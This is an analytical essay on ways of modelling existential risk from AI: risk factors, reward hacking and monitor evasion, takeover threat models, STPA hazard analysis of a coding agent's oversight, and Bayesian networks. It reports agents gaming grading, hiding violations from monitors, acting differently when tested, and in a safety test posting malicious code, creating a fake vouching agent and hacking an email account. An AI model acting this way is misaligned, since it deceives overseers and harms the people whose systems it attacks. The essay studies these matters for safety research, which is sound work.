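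Hendrycks and Mazeika don't quite follow their own warning. They extend the equation by dividing by "ability to cope", and argue that the risk of an existential catastrophe is infinite because nobody can recover from one. That conclusion holds only if the division is literal. A literal division would also make every existential risk equally infinite, however improbable, so the equation couldn't be used to compare asteroids with great-power war. The equation is more useful as a checklist of places to intervene than as a method of calculation.

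### AI as a factor in other risks

AI can be a risk factor itself, as well as a danger that factors such as rivalry make worse. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI systems that already existed then could raise the risk of nuclear war, pandemics and other catastrophes, whether or not AI ever reaches human-level intelligence. They focus on AI's effects on the balance of power and the security of information.

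One of their pathways runs through relations between states. Governments that believe they are in an AI arms race may cooperate less on AI and other issues, take fewer safety precautions, and spend more on autonomous weapons. That would raise the chance of armed conflict and draw money and attention away from other dangers. Another concerns relations between states and large technology companies. When Australia proposed in February 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted what Australian news outlets could do on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. Governments that struggle to regulate such companies may also struggle to make them put safety before profit. A third involves surveillance, which gives states more knowledge of their citizens and more power over them.

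Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a plausible case that such pathways exist, but they do not estimate their strength. They also leave out almost all of AI's benefits, as they acknowledge. Ord's measure requires the net effect, which cannot be estimated without those benefits. For instance, if AI helped to detect new diseases early, the fall in pandemic risk might offset some of the rise in other risks.

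These pathways also don't fit well into the usual division of AI harms into misuse, where someone deliberately uses a system to cause harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in harmful ways that nobody intended. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen explain that the governance researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe added a third category, *structural risk*, for harm that arises because a technology "shapes the broader environment" in disruptive ways. Suppose AI made it much easier to find submarines. A country that relies on hidden submarines to deter a nuclear attack might then fear losing them all in a surprise strike, and might decide to fire first in a crisis. The detection system would have worked as intended, and its owners might never have planned to attack anyone.

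An analyst who builds scenarios from a list of attackers and malfunctions would probably miss this case, though a scenario could be written for it once someone had thought of it. The condition to model is how secure each government believes its weapons to be. This varies by degree and matters in every crisis, whatever sets the crisis off.

### Sudden catastrophe and slow accumulation

Whether an analysis should start from factors also depends on what kind of catastrophe people expect. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes two hypotheses. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.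 Kasirzadeh thinks most discussion of existential risk from AI has assumed the first and neglected the second.

She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each of these problems makes others worse. For example, people who have lost their jobs and trust nothing they read are easier to manipulate, and a government that fears unrest watches its citizens more closely, which makes them trust it less.

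Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, to explain how such a process could end in collapse. A small disturbance spreads through the connections, grows as other parts react to it, and may eventually push the system past a threshold where it changes abruptly. Power cuts can spread this way when one station fails and its load shifts to others, which may then fail too.

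In an example with invented numbers, a society faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a shock larger than 50 on some scale, and a 1 in 50 chance of one larger than 20. If it can withstand shocks of up to 50, its chance of collapse over ten years is about 1%. If years of smaller disruptions reduce that limit to 20, the chance rises to about 18%, even though the shocks are no more frequent or severe. The trigger for the collapse would be an event such as a bank failure or a disputed election, of a kind that the society had survived many times.

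As with the gradual loss of accounting jobs, there is no weakest link to protect. If the bank had survived, something else would probably have set off the collapse a few years later. The contributions are also partly interchangeable, since a loss of trust might do as much damage as a loss of jobs. The risk of collapse depends on the level of resilience and on what is wearing it down, both of which are factors.

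The accumulative hypothesis has a serious gap of its own, because it depends on a critical threshold and nobody knows where that threshold lies or how close society is to it. Kasirzadeh lists ways to approach the question, including historical precedents and expert judgement, but leaves estimating the threshold to other work. A thought experiment can show that a path is coherent, but not that it is likely. Societies have also recovered from wars and depressions that did far more damage than any AI system has yet done.

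Factors fit the decisive view of existential risk as well as the accumulative hypothesis. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as a leading example of the decisive view because he defines an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event", yet Ord also made risk factors a standard idea in the field. A factor such as rivalry can raise both kinds of risk, since it could wear down institutions for decades or lead one laboratory to switch on a dangerous system too early.

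### The AI Transition Model

The *AI Transition Model* of the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, is an attempt to organize the whole subject around aggregate factors. Seven broad "root factors" (the term comes from this model) influence three scenarios, which lead to two outcomes. The model usefully keeps causes, courses of events and results in separate columns.

The links between the columns are less helpful. The model's table lets all seven factors influence all three scenarios, which gives all 21 possible arrows. In such a diagram, an arrow means that one thing may affect another, and a missing arrow means that it has no direct effect. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim because evidence could disprove it. With every arrow included, the diagram fits any pattern of influence, even one where a single factor has a huge effect on a scenario and the other six have almost none.

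The arrows might still all be correct, since factors this broad probably do nearly all affect one another, at least slightly. But the useful information is the direction and strength of each effect, which the arrows alone don't show. Ord's estimate for great-power war is a guess, but it is specific enough that a critic can argue the true figure is a hundredth of the total risk rather than a tenth.

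### Factors without a pathway

Critics of this approach object that people can't decide what to do about a factor without knowing the pathway by which it affects risk. "Reduce competition" could mean merging companies, taxing computing power, signing a treaty or sharing safety research, which would have quite different effects. It may not even make sense to speak of a single effect of changing such an aggregate. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a list of challenges to the book's claims, also questions whether people can identify factors reliably or rank them, particularly for catastrophes with little or no precedent.

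Sometimes it is unclear whether a factor raises or lowers risk. Ord's book lists global economic stagnation as a likely risk factor, and a stagnant world might be more prone to conflict and spend less on safety. It might also develop dangerous technologies more slowly, giving people longer to prepare. Ord acknowledges that some variables raise existential risk over part of their range and lower it over another. Advice to increase or reduce such a variable is useless until somebody works out where on the range the world is now, which requires some account of how the variable affects risk.

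Ord also worries about how people will use the idea. Education and prosperity may well be security factors, so people can claim that almost any worthwhile project reduces existential risk. He told Wiblin and colleagues that those who care about existential risk might drift into general good works that many others already support, and neglect specific dangers that hardly anyone is working on. A factor can be very important and still be a poor choice to work on if so many things affect it that one person's contribution is negligible.

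Hendrycks and Mazeika call it simplistic to require all safety work to show that it reduces a risk directly. Older methods of accident analysis look for a root cause that sets off a sequence of events, but accidents in complex systems often have several causes that feed back on one another. Researchers who work only on what they can link directly to a particular failure will ignore influences such as an organisation's attitude to safety, the resources of its safety team and the pressure to release products quickly. Hendrycks and Mazeika also cite the cost of safety features. If researchers make a safeguard cheaper, more designers will include it, and nobody has to predict which accident it will prevent.

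This means that researchers don't need a complete chain from the work to the failure, but they still need some pathway. The example of cheaper safeguards is persuasive because it includes a short one, in which lower cost leads to wider use and wider use leads to fewer failures. Researchers could check both steps by comparing companies. Doctors likewise had good reason to warn people against smoking long before anyone understood how tobacco smoke damages DNA, because they could count deaths among smokers and non-smokers. There are no such counts for existential catastrophes, so claims about their broadest causes rest mostly on judgement.

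The case for starting from factors is therefore strongest when the condition is fairly specific and smaller incidents provide evidence about it. Monitoring, internet access and the resources of safety teams meet both criteria, but a factor such as "how well aligned AI systems are" does not, even though it could be among the most important.

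## Starting from mechanisms: the specific ways a system goes wrong

Many researchers who work on AI models start with the pathway to harm, particularly processes they can reproduce, such as a model cheating on its tests. Unlike an AI takeover, this is something researchers can study in a laboratory on a modest budget.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes one of the best-known cases, in which a system learned to play a boat-racing video game. It was trained by reinforcement learning, a method that gives a system points (the "reward") and adjusts it to earn more of them. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a system with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the system found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it crashed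 into other boats and caught fire, it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

In a case like this, researchers can reward the system for finishing instead and see whether the circling stops. They can also train many copies and count how many find the lagoon. Engineers can then apply any fix that works to other systems with the same flaw. Longer scenarios also depend on such results. If someone predicts that AI systems will gain power by cheating, the prediction fails if the systems don't cheat, however carefully the rest of the scenario has been worked out.

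A mechanism can also yield predictions before anyone runs an experiment. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, works out when training favours breaking a safety rule. The agent earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches a violation, so violations pay when

extra reward from breaking the rule > penalty × chance of getting caught.

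In an invented example, an agent completes 40% of its missions if it obeys the rules and 90% if it doesn't, and each success earns one point. Breaking the rules therefore gains it 0.5 points per mission on average. If the penalty is 2 points and a monitor catches 20% of violations, the expected penalty is only 0.4 points, so training favours breaking the rules. A monitor that catches 30% raises the expected penalty to 0.6 points, and training favours obeying them. But the agent keeps learning, and if it learns to hide violations well enough that the monitor catches only 10%, training favours breaking the rules again. This is why Baum warns that more training can make a system less safe.

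Describing mechanisms may also help people who disagree about AI understand one another. Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, observes in the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* that smart people on different sides of the debate often talk past each other. She finds it useful to be as clear as possible about the technical paths that might produce harmful agents. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah says that a threat model needs both a "development model", which describes how people will build powerful AI, and a "risk model", which describes how that AI leads to catastrophe. The risk model helps researchers find solutions, and the development model helps ensure that those solutions apply to real systems. Both models must describe the same kind of AI. When Shah gave the talk, he thought the field had no compelling examples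 of either model.

### Technical causes and paths to harm

*Threat Model Literature Review*, written in 2022 by safety researchers at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), covers the main published accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. To help researchers choose projects, it sorts these accounts by technical cause and by the path from that cause to catastrophe.

They used two technical causes, *specification gaming* and *goal misgeneralisation*. In specification gaming, bad feedback during training teaches the system to do something its designers didn't want. They counted feedback as good if it rewards exactly the outputs a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. In goal misgeneralisation, the system meets a situation unlike its training and competently pursues the wrong goal. A system that breaks down in a new situation isn't an example of this, because its abilities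 have to carry over even though the intended goal does not.

A programming agent could go wrong in either way. If it earns reward whenever a program passes its tests, it may learn to rewrite the tests, which is specification gaming. Even if the feedback is good, because nobody can tamper with the tests and every test in training is correct, "make the program work" and "make the tests pass" earn the same reward, so the agent could learn either goal. When a customer later gives it a faulty test, an agent that learned to make the tests pass will damage a working program to pass it. Stricter grading should help with the first problem, but the second calls for more varied training, including tasks where the tests are wrong.

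The boundary is less clear than the example suggests. As the team acknowledged, one bad grade among a million makes a failure count as specification gaming, even if that grade made no difference. Graders also see only part of what happens, and a sufficiently capable system could fake the evidence they rely on, so the quality of the feedback depends partly on the system's capability.

The accounts also described two kinds of path to catastrophe. In one, *misaligned power-seeking*, a system with the wrong goal acquires power because power is useful for almost any goal. In the other, catastrophe results from the interaction of many systems that society depends on and can't easily stop. Five of the accounts and the team's own consensus view combined both technical causes with power-seeking. None traced a path from goal misgeneralisation through the interaction of many systems, and the team could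 not tell whether this gap in the literature meant the path was unlikely or merely neglected. The team had excluded catastrophes that come mainly from poor human decisions about how to use AI.

### One mechanism, several takeovers

By 2021 researchers had described at least seven ways AI might take over. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, wrote three of them. The table sorts all seven by mechanism. "Bad objective" means training rewards the wrong thing, which roughly corresponds to specification gaming. "Wrong lesson" means the system learns a goal other than the one training rewards, which roughly corresponds to goal misgeneralisation.

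| What happens | Pace | Who takes over | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system suddenly becomes superintelligent | Sudden | One system | Either |
| Systems that run whole industries leap ahead within months and use up what people need to live | Sudden | Many | Bad objective |
| Systems pursue measures such as reported crime, and people slowly lose control | Gradual | Many | Bad objective |
| Systems learn to make the world look good to human judges, and finally seize the sensors | Gradual | Many | Bad objective |
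| Automated companies maximise output at people's expense | Gradual | Many | Bad objective |
| Systems with unrelated goals behave well until a crisis gives them an opening | Gradual | Many | Wrong lesson |
| One system invests in itself until it can defeat its rivals | Gradual | One system | Either |

A bad objective can lead to six of the seven stories, so better objectives would make a large share of them less likely, but would do little about systems that behave well until a crisis. In the first row, the mechanism hardly matters, because once a single system can overpower everyone, people are in much the same position whether it pursues what its training rewarded or something else.

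The same mechanism can also lead to different outcomes, depending on how crude the system's objective is and how hard companies are competing. Systems that pursue a rich set of measures of human welfare might leave many people alive, because mass deaths would show up in those measures. Systems that maximise output have no such reason to keep people alive. They would also be likely to cause visible accidents earlier, so a scenario involving them has to assume unusually fierce competition to explain why people keep deploying them after the warnings.

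Both classifications predate the wide use of AI agents, and some of what they treated as hypothetical has since happened. Baum's analysis, for example, is an attempt to explain a real incident in which an AI model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers have also questioned the categories. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo, who did the underlying research at OpenAI, proposes dropping the usual distinction between misuse and misalignment. One practical reason to do so is that detecting a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave takes similar work whether an employee planted it or it arose by accident in training. Other analysts focus on the organisation around the model rather than the model itself.

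### A hazard analysis, step by step

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's work on complex systems such as aircraft. It treats an accident as a loss of control, which can happen even when no part has broken. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) apply STPA to an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They reconstructed a generic version of such a company from public documents.

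The analysts first list six *losses* that the company wants to avoid. These include lost revenue and reputation, but the analysis concentrates on the loss of proprietary information and the loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure. The analysts then identify eight *hazards*, which are states of the system that lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. One hazard is that safeguards don't match the abilities of the model in use. Reversing this hazard gives a requirement that safeguards match those abilities at all times. A further requirement is that the company detect any mismatch, then strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

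The next step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. A safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent itself are all controllers, and they ultimately affect the company's code. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up.

The analysts then check each command for *unsafe control actions*. A command can be unsafe because somebody fails to give it, gives it when they shouldn't, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For example, the safety team might fail to give the command to shut down an agent that is producing harmful output, might give it to an agent that is working normally, or might give it after the damage is done. This command can't be stopped too soon or continued too long, because shutting down is a single act.

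Finally, they look for *loss scenarios* that would explain each unsafe action. The shutdown might come too late because the team saw the problem but needed approval from someone else. The warning might have sat in a queue, or got lost among hundreds of routine alerts. Or automated systems might already have picked up the harmful code. (Despite the name, a loss scenario in STPA is closer to a mechanism than to a full course of events, because it explains why control failed.)

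The public documents suggest that, where companies give a figure, a human reviews a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends. If the agent's code went live after 10 minutes, a shutdown at 30 minutes would come 20 minutes too late, even if the monitor worked and the reviewer made the right decision. One remedy would be to hold the code until the review is finished. Engineers could do that without knowing why the agent wrote harmful code.

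STPA is attractive mainly because it can identify hazards even when nothing has malfunctioned. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that an AI system can operate exactly as its training intended and still create a hazard. They also make clear that their framework doesn't attempt to solve alignment. This limits the method, because a company that finds every delay in its oversight still won't know whether its agent is trying to exploit those delays.

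Carlucci and colleagues chose STPA over fault trees and similar methods because those methods trace accidents to the failure of individual parts. They used a second method to look for ways oversight could decay through ordinary use. For example, an agent's code gradually fills the company's codebase, and reviewers come to judge new code against it. If the agent has a systematic bias, that bias ends up in the tests meant to catch it. They also found that published safety frameworks name somebody who can approve internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody who can pause or restrict it afterwards, so outsiders can't check whether such a person exists.

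They give no likelihoods and don't rank the hazards, because that would require incident histories and figures on how quickly staff respond to alerts, which companies don't publish. They think numbers without such data would look better founded than they are. A language model helped to produce about 250 loss scenarios, and a second instance of the model grouped them into 35 types. Other analysts might have drawn the diagram differently. The result is best used as a list of things for a company to check against its own records.

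### From the first failure to permanent loss

STPA does not extend beyond the company, so for catastrophic risks the analyst has to trace the path further. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces such paths for six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Companies that build the most advanced models already test for abilities related to the first three. Chin added the others because they work differently and people increasingly see them as credible.

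For each risk, Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence. For weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is a model with relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a dangerous agent such as a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin then uses a flowchart to trace how an example scenario, combined with other risk sources, leads to concrete harms, which can be physical, emotional, economic or environmental, or a loss of autonomy. The flowchart shows where that course of events could be interrupted. Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether the causes form a linear chain or a feedback loop. These dimensions suggest broad precautions, such as checking customers' identities where misuse is deliberate.

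Calling a capability the hazard makes it easy to connect the charts to the tests that companies already run, but it puts a factor where a reader might expect a mechanism. A model's knowledge of biology doesn't release a pathogen by itself, and the same knowledge helps medical researchers. Most of the explanation therefore has to come from the steps between hazard and event, which the flowchart shows as arrows but doesn't justify by itself.

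Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, are stricter about the links between steps. In their main sequence, a hazardous process involving AI has serious effects in the real world, these spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, and a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows. Preservation and recovery then fail too, which makes the loss permanent. They insist that each link needs its own empirical or theoretical argument, and that evidence for one step does not automatically support the others. For example, an experiment in which a model deceives its overseers is relevant to the start of this sequence, but it is not evidence that the effects would spread across continents or that survivors couldn't rebuild.

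The outcomes at the end of the sequence also need to be distinguished carefully. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between human extinction, a collapse that permanently destroys the capacity for a viable civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Anyone who argues that humans would go extinct has to explain why people in scattered places and very different circumstances would all fail to survive. People might permanently lose influence without any disaster, by handing over one decision after another until they had no realistic way to take them back. But the loss is not permanent if people can still replace the system or change the rules.

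Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate the chance of catastrophe, unlike the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who put a probability on each step of a similar argument. They note that a safeguard that blocks one essential step reduces the risk from that path, but that harm may still occur through another.

### Christiano's warning

Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he began with what he called the most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". The sentence includes a scenario, a time frame and a rough likelihood, but no mechanism.

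He then defined the scenario as one in which AI systems pursuing goals of their own would "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a single person trying to stop the US military. He treated the outcomes separately. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after it, and that even if they didn't, humanity would lose its self-determination.

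He put the risk at roughly 50% if development continues as fast as possible, and hoped that governments would slow it down. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that would slow them down much. These figures are compatible because a 50% risk spread evenly over three years would be about 21% a year, and he expects much of the danger to come later in the period.

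The mechanism is the same as in the boat race. Training rewards systems for high scores rather than for helping people, and they learn to game the grading. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports Christiano's example, in which the UK AI Security Institute tested an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude. To complete a challenge, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When a human maintainer stood in its way, it hid the evidence and created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request. It also hacked the maintainer's email.

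The test is good evidence that an agent can deceive people who get in its way, but weaker evidence that score-based training caused the deception, since the behaviour could have other explanations. The agent was also still working on its assigned challenge, whereas a takeover requires systems that seek lasting control.

The argument from gamed grading to takeover relies on several links, which belong to different layers. The most important is a forecast about a factor, Christiano's estimate of about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. Weak security at AI companies is another factor. It makes delaying a dangerous system risky, because someone might steal the system in the meantime. He also doubts that companies' risk assessment and governance are mature enough for them to notice trouble in time. A further link is a mechanism. *Expert warns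 AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano as saying that AI systems can recognise when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour. The last link is a step in the scenario, in which AI systems recruit human allies and confuse the public about who is responsible, so that governments struggle to act.

Some of these links have more evidence than others. The fake user in the UK test is a small example of an agent fabricating support, which is some evidence for the last step. But the test has no bearing on how soon superintelligence will arrive or whether a government could still shut it down. Somebody could accept everything Christiano says about training and still reject his forecast because they expect slower progress. Fixing today's cheating would not be enough to answer him, because he told Patel that better grading should help for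 the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

### From the laboratory to the world

Sceptics can object that laboratory demonstrations are weak evidence of how likely a mechanism is to cause harm in practice. Experimenters often design a situation to bring out bad behaviour, for example by giving a model a goal it can reach only by cheating. If the model cheats in a fifth of trials, that is its rate in that situation, which ordinary users may rarely create. A deployed system may also have safeguards that the experiment left out.

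These mechanisms now appear outside experiments too, which partly answers the objection. The agents in the Medicare breach and the Hugging Face incident attacked real systems, and no researcher had asked them to. Baum's analysis gives a reason to expect more such cases, since the incentive to break rules comes from a common way of training agents and doesn't depend on an artificial test. It also suggests that laboratory results could make agents look safer than they are, because an agent that can tell safety training from ordinary work may learn to obey the rules only during safety training.

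However, it is easier to tell from a real incident that something went wrong than to tell why. Nobody has publicly established what led the Medicare agent to trespass, and Baum's account of the Hugging Face attack is an argument about incentives; other explanations could be as plausible. Calculating a failure rate from a handful of incidents also requires knowing how many runs passed without trouble.

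Experiments are still useful for comparisons. They can show that a change in training halves how often agents trespass, even though neither rate applies outside the laboratory. To estimate a real rate, analysts also need to know how often the dangerous situation arises. Suppose that in an experiment, an agent breaks in on 20% of the occasions when the permitted route is blocked and a vulnerable one is open. If that situation arises in one real task out of 10,000, the agent would break in once in every 50,000 tasks, or 20,000 times in a billion tasks.

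## Putting every layer into one causal network

The estimate of one break-in per 50,000 tasks combined an experiment on a mechanism with a count of how often the dangerous situation arises. Some risk modellers want to make such combinations routine by drawing all four layers in a single causal diagram and attaching probabilities to it.

They argue that the layers belong to one causal system, so analysing them separately loses information. In a single diagram, an analyst can trace the effects of better monitoring to the harm, even where monitoring acts at more than one point, as it did in the Medicare breach.

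A shared diagram can also reveal disagreements between researchers whose overall estimates match. Two researchers might both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10%, one because she thinks dangerous goals are likely but governments will contain them, the other because he thinks such goals are rare but nobody could contain them. They would probably support different policies. If both filled in the same diagram, they would see that they disagree about how likely dangerous goals are and how likely containment is.

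### How a Bayesian network computes

The usual tool for this is the Bayesian network, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised in the 1980s. It is a diagram in which arrows connect variables without forming loops. A variable's "parents" are the variables whose arrows point to it, and each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values.

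The invented example below is a chain of three variables that describe an AI company.

| Variable | Layer | Parent | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company is in a close race with a rival | Factor | None | 50% |
| Its agents have learned to game their grading | Mechanism | Race | 60% in a race, 20% otherwise |
| One of its agents breaks into an outside system within a year | Scenario | Gaming | 30% if the agents game their grading, 5% otherwise |

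To find the probability of any full combination, the analyst multiplies one entry from each table:

P(race, gaming, break-in) = P(race) × P(gaming | race) × P(break-in | gaming),

where the vertical bar means "given". A race, gaming and a break-in therefore occur together with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09. Three other combinations also include a break-in. Their probabilities are 0.01 (race, no gaming), 0.03 (gaming, no race) and 0.02 (neither), so the total chance of a break-in is 15%.

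The analyst can use the same tables to update the chance of a break-in. It rises to 20% if the analyst learns that the company is in a race, and falls to 10% if there is no race. The analyst can also infer causes from effects. If the analyst learns that a break-in has happened, the chance that the agents game their grading rises from 40% to 80%, and the chance of a race from 50% to 67%.

The network has no arrow directly from the race to the break-in. Once the analyst knows whether the agents game their grading, learning about the race doesn't change the probability of a break-in, so gaming is said to *screen off* the race from the break-in. Assumptions like this keep large networks manageable. A table of every combination of 20 two-valued variables would have more than a million entries, but a network in which no variable has more than three parents needs at most 160 probabilities.

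Suppose a second analyst thinks gaming comes from the way everyone trains agents and is 60% likely with or without a race. The first analyst expects ending a race to cut the chance of a break-in from 20% to 10%, while the second expects it to stay at 20%. They disagree about only one table entry, and an experiment or a comparison of companies might settle it.

### Observing a variable and setting it

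If an inspector finds that a company's agents game their grading, the chance that the company is in a race rises from 50% to 75%, because races make gaming more common. But if a researcher deliberately trains the agents to game their grading, the chance of a race stays at 50%. The researcher caused the gaming, so it is not evidence of a race. To calculate the effect of setting a variable, the analyst deletes the arrows that point to it, fixes its value and computes as before. Pearl writes setting the gaming variable as do(gaming), to distinguish it from observing gaming.

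In the simple chain, the chance of a break-in is 30% whether somebody observes gaming or causes it. That changes if the race also affects break-ins directly, for example because companies in a hurry skimp on monitoring. With an arrow from the race to the break-in, the last table has four entries.

| Chance of a break-in | Close race | No race |
|---|---|---|
| Agents game their grading | 40% | 20% |
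| Agents do not | 9% | 3% |

If engineers set gaming to "yes" at every company, the chance of a break-in would be 30%, and if they set it to "no", it would be 6%, so a cure for gaming would remove 24 percentage points of risk. An analyst who only compared companies might expect the cure to remove 30 points, because break-ins occur at 35% of companies with gaming and 5% of those without. But part of that gap comes from poor monitoring, since three quarters of the companies with gaming are in a race, compared with a third of the others.

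This distinction is the main reason for drawing a causal diagram instead of collecting correlations. It also means a misplaced arrow leads to a wrong conclusion about policy, even when the network fits every observation.

### Mapping the whole debate

In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a map of the main disagreements about AI safety and how they depend on one another. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) set out to extend it. The project began with a year of funding from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, and many participants were volunteers. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Manheim, 2021) introduced a series of articles on the new map and the plan to turn it into software that could take probabilities as inputs. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) is the summary report.

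The map's main kinds of node are disputed hypotheses, research agendas that might make AI safer, and catastrophe scenarios. The team grouped the nodes into modules, many of which deal with "high-level machine intelligence", roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work.

| Module | Question it covers |
|---|---|
| Analogies and general priors | What do cases such as human evolution suggest about AI? |
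| Paths to high-level machine intelligence | Which technologies could lead to it, and when? |
| Takeoff | Will progress after that be gradual or sudden? |
| Mesa-optimisation | Will training produce systems that pursue goals of their own? |
| Research agendas | Which approaches to safety would work, and what would they prevent? |
| Failure modes | How could people lose control? |

The failure modes are the map's main outputs. A misaligned system results if high-level machine intelligence arrives, nobody has aligned it in advance, and people can't correct it as they go. Whether they can correct it depends partly on a factor, the speed of progress, and partly on a mechanism, whether the system hides its aims. One type of catastrophe then requires a misaligned project to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to overcome all opposition. In the other type, no single project gains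 this advantage, and people lose control as many systems pursue crude targets, seize power together or intensify competition until it destroys most of what people value.

Some of these nodes contain a calculation. One way for a project to gain a decisive advantage is to grow until it accounts for more than half of the world's output. If it starts at 1% and everyone else's output stays level, it needs about 6.6 doublings. With a one-year lead over its rivals, it gets there before they catch up if it doubles every month, but not if it doubles every year. The team treated the chance of success by this route as a lower bound on the chance of a decisive advantage, since people have taken over countries by manipulation while owning very little.

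The map stops at points of no return and does not model the deaths or other losses that follow, so the outcome layer is mostly missing. The team also acknowledged that the map's logic was too binary. For example, it left out recovery from a temporary loss of control and worlds in which some systems are aligned and others are not.

More importantly, an arrow in MTAIR means that information about one node should change the estimate for another, even if the first doesn't cause the second. For example, human evolution may be evidence about how fast AI will improve, but it doesn't make AI improve. Such arrows are reasonable in a map of arguments, but a user can't calculate the effect of a policy by setting a node and following the arrows unless every arrow on the way is causal.

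The team made less progress on the numbers than on the map. In 2021 the quantitative half of the project was still largely a plan to ask experts for probabilities and combine them by simulation. The 2022 report describes initial software that can take such estimates, but there seems to be no published version of the whole map with experts' probabilities filled in. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a later thesis, describes a software demonstration that put numbers on a narrower part, using Joe Carlsmith's step-by-step argument about power-seeking AI as its "inside view", the estimate that comes from reasoning through the details.

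*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* offers an interactive model built on the same argument, which users can combine with outside evidence such as market interest rates. People who discussed the model for the article wanted to give the outside evidence as much weight as the model's own estimate, which was more than the default. With equal weights, a model estimate of 5% and an outside estimate of 1% would average to 3%. The choice of weight could change the result more than many of the model's causal links do.

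### Extracting networks from texts

In the thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) aims to use language models for the slow work of turning written arguments into networks. The system, AMTAIR, has two stages. First, a language model lists the claims in a text and identifies which claims influence which others, and a person can check the result. The software then generates a question for each probability the network needs, and the language model answers with any figures given in the text and infers the rest.

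AMTAIR turned Carlsmith's report into a network of 23 variables and 29 arrows, with more than 100 probability questions. One variable is whether a company deploys a system that may be misaligned. In the extracted table, the chance of deployment is 90% if the incentives to build are strong and the AI deceives people, 75% with strong incentives alone, 60% with deception alone, and 30% with neither.

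To get a human baseline, Meyer asked two people with experience in formal logic to extract a network from Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paper on AI as a risk factor. *AMTAIR*, the chapter on the system's design, reports that their networks had very similar structures but their probabilities differed by up to 30 percentage points. For instance, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen write that AI "may intensify cyber warfare", which Meyer thinks a reasonable reader could take to mean anything from 40% to 70%. Each person needed four to six hours, while AMTAIR processed the paper in under two minutes.

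The two readers' agreement on structure is encouraging, but two readers of one paper are a small sample, and their agreement with each other does not test the software. Meyer leaves full validation to future work. Many of the chapter's claims about accuracy are expectations, including a figure of 70–80% for structure, the level at which Meyer thinks the system would become useful.

The printed examples also contain errors. In the Carlsmith network, the chance that humanity permanently loses power to AI is 20.8%. The chance of an existential catastrophe is 95% if that happens and zero otherwise. The overall chance of catastrophe should therefore be 0.208 × 0.95, or about 20%, but the printed figure is 5%. In the textbook example of rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, the conditional probabilities imply a 32% chance that the sprinkler is on and a 45% chance that the grass is wet, but the printed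 table swaps these figures.

Both errors arise because AMTAIR gets the conditional tables and the overall probabilities from the language model, and the two can conflict. A Bayesian network needs only the tables, because they determine every overall probability. The design includes a consistency check between the stages, but it evidently didn't catch these cases. Computing the overall probabilities from the tables would fix the problem.

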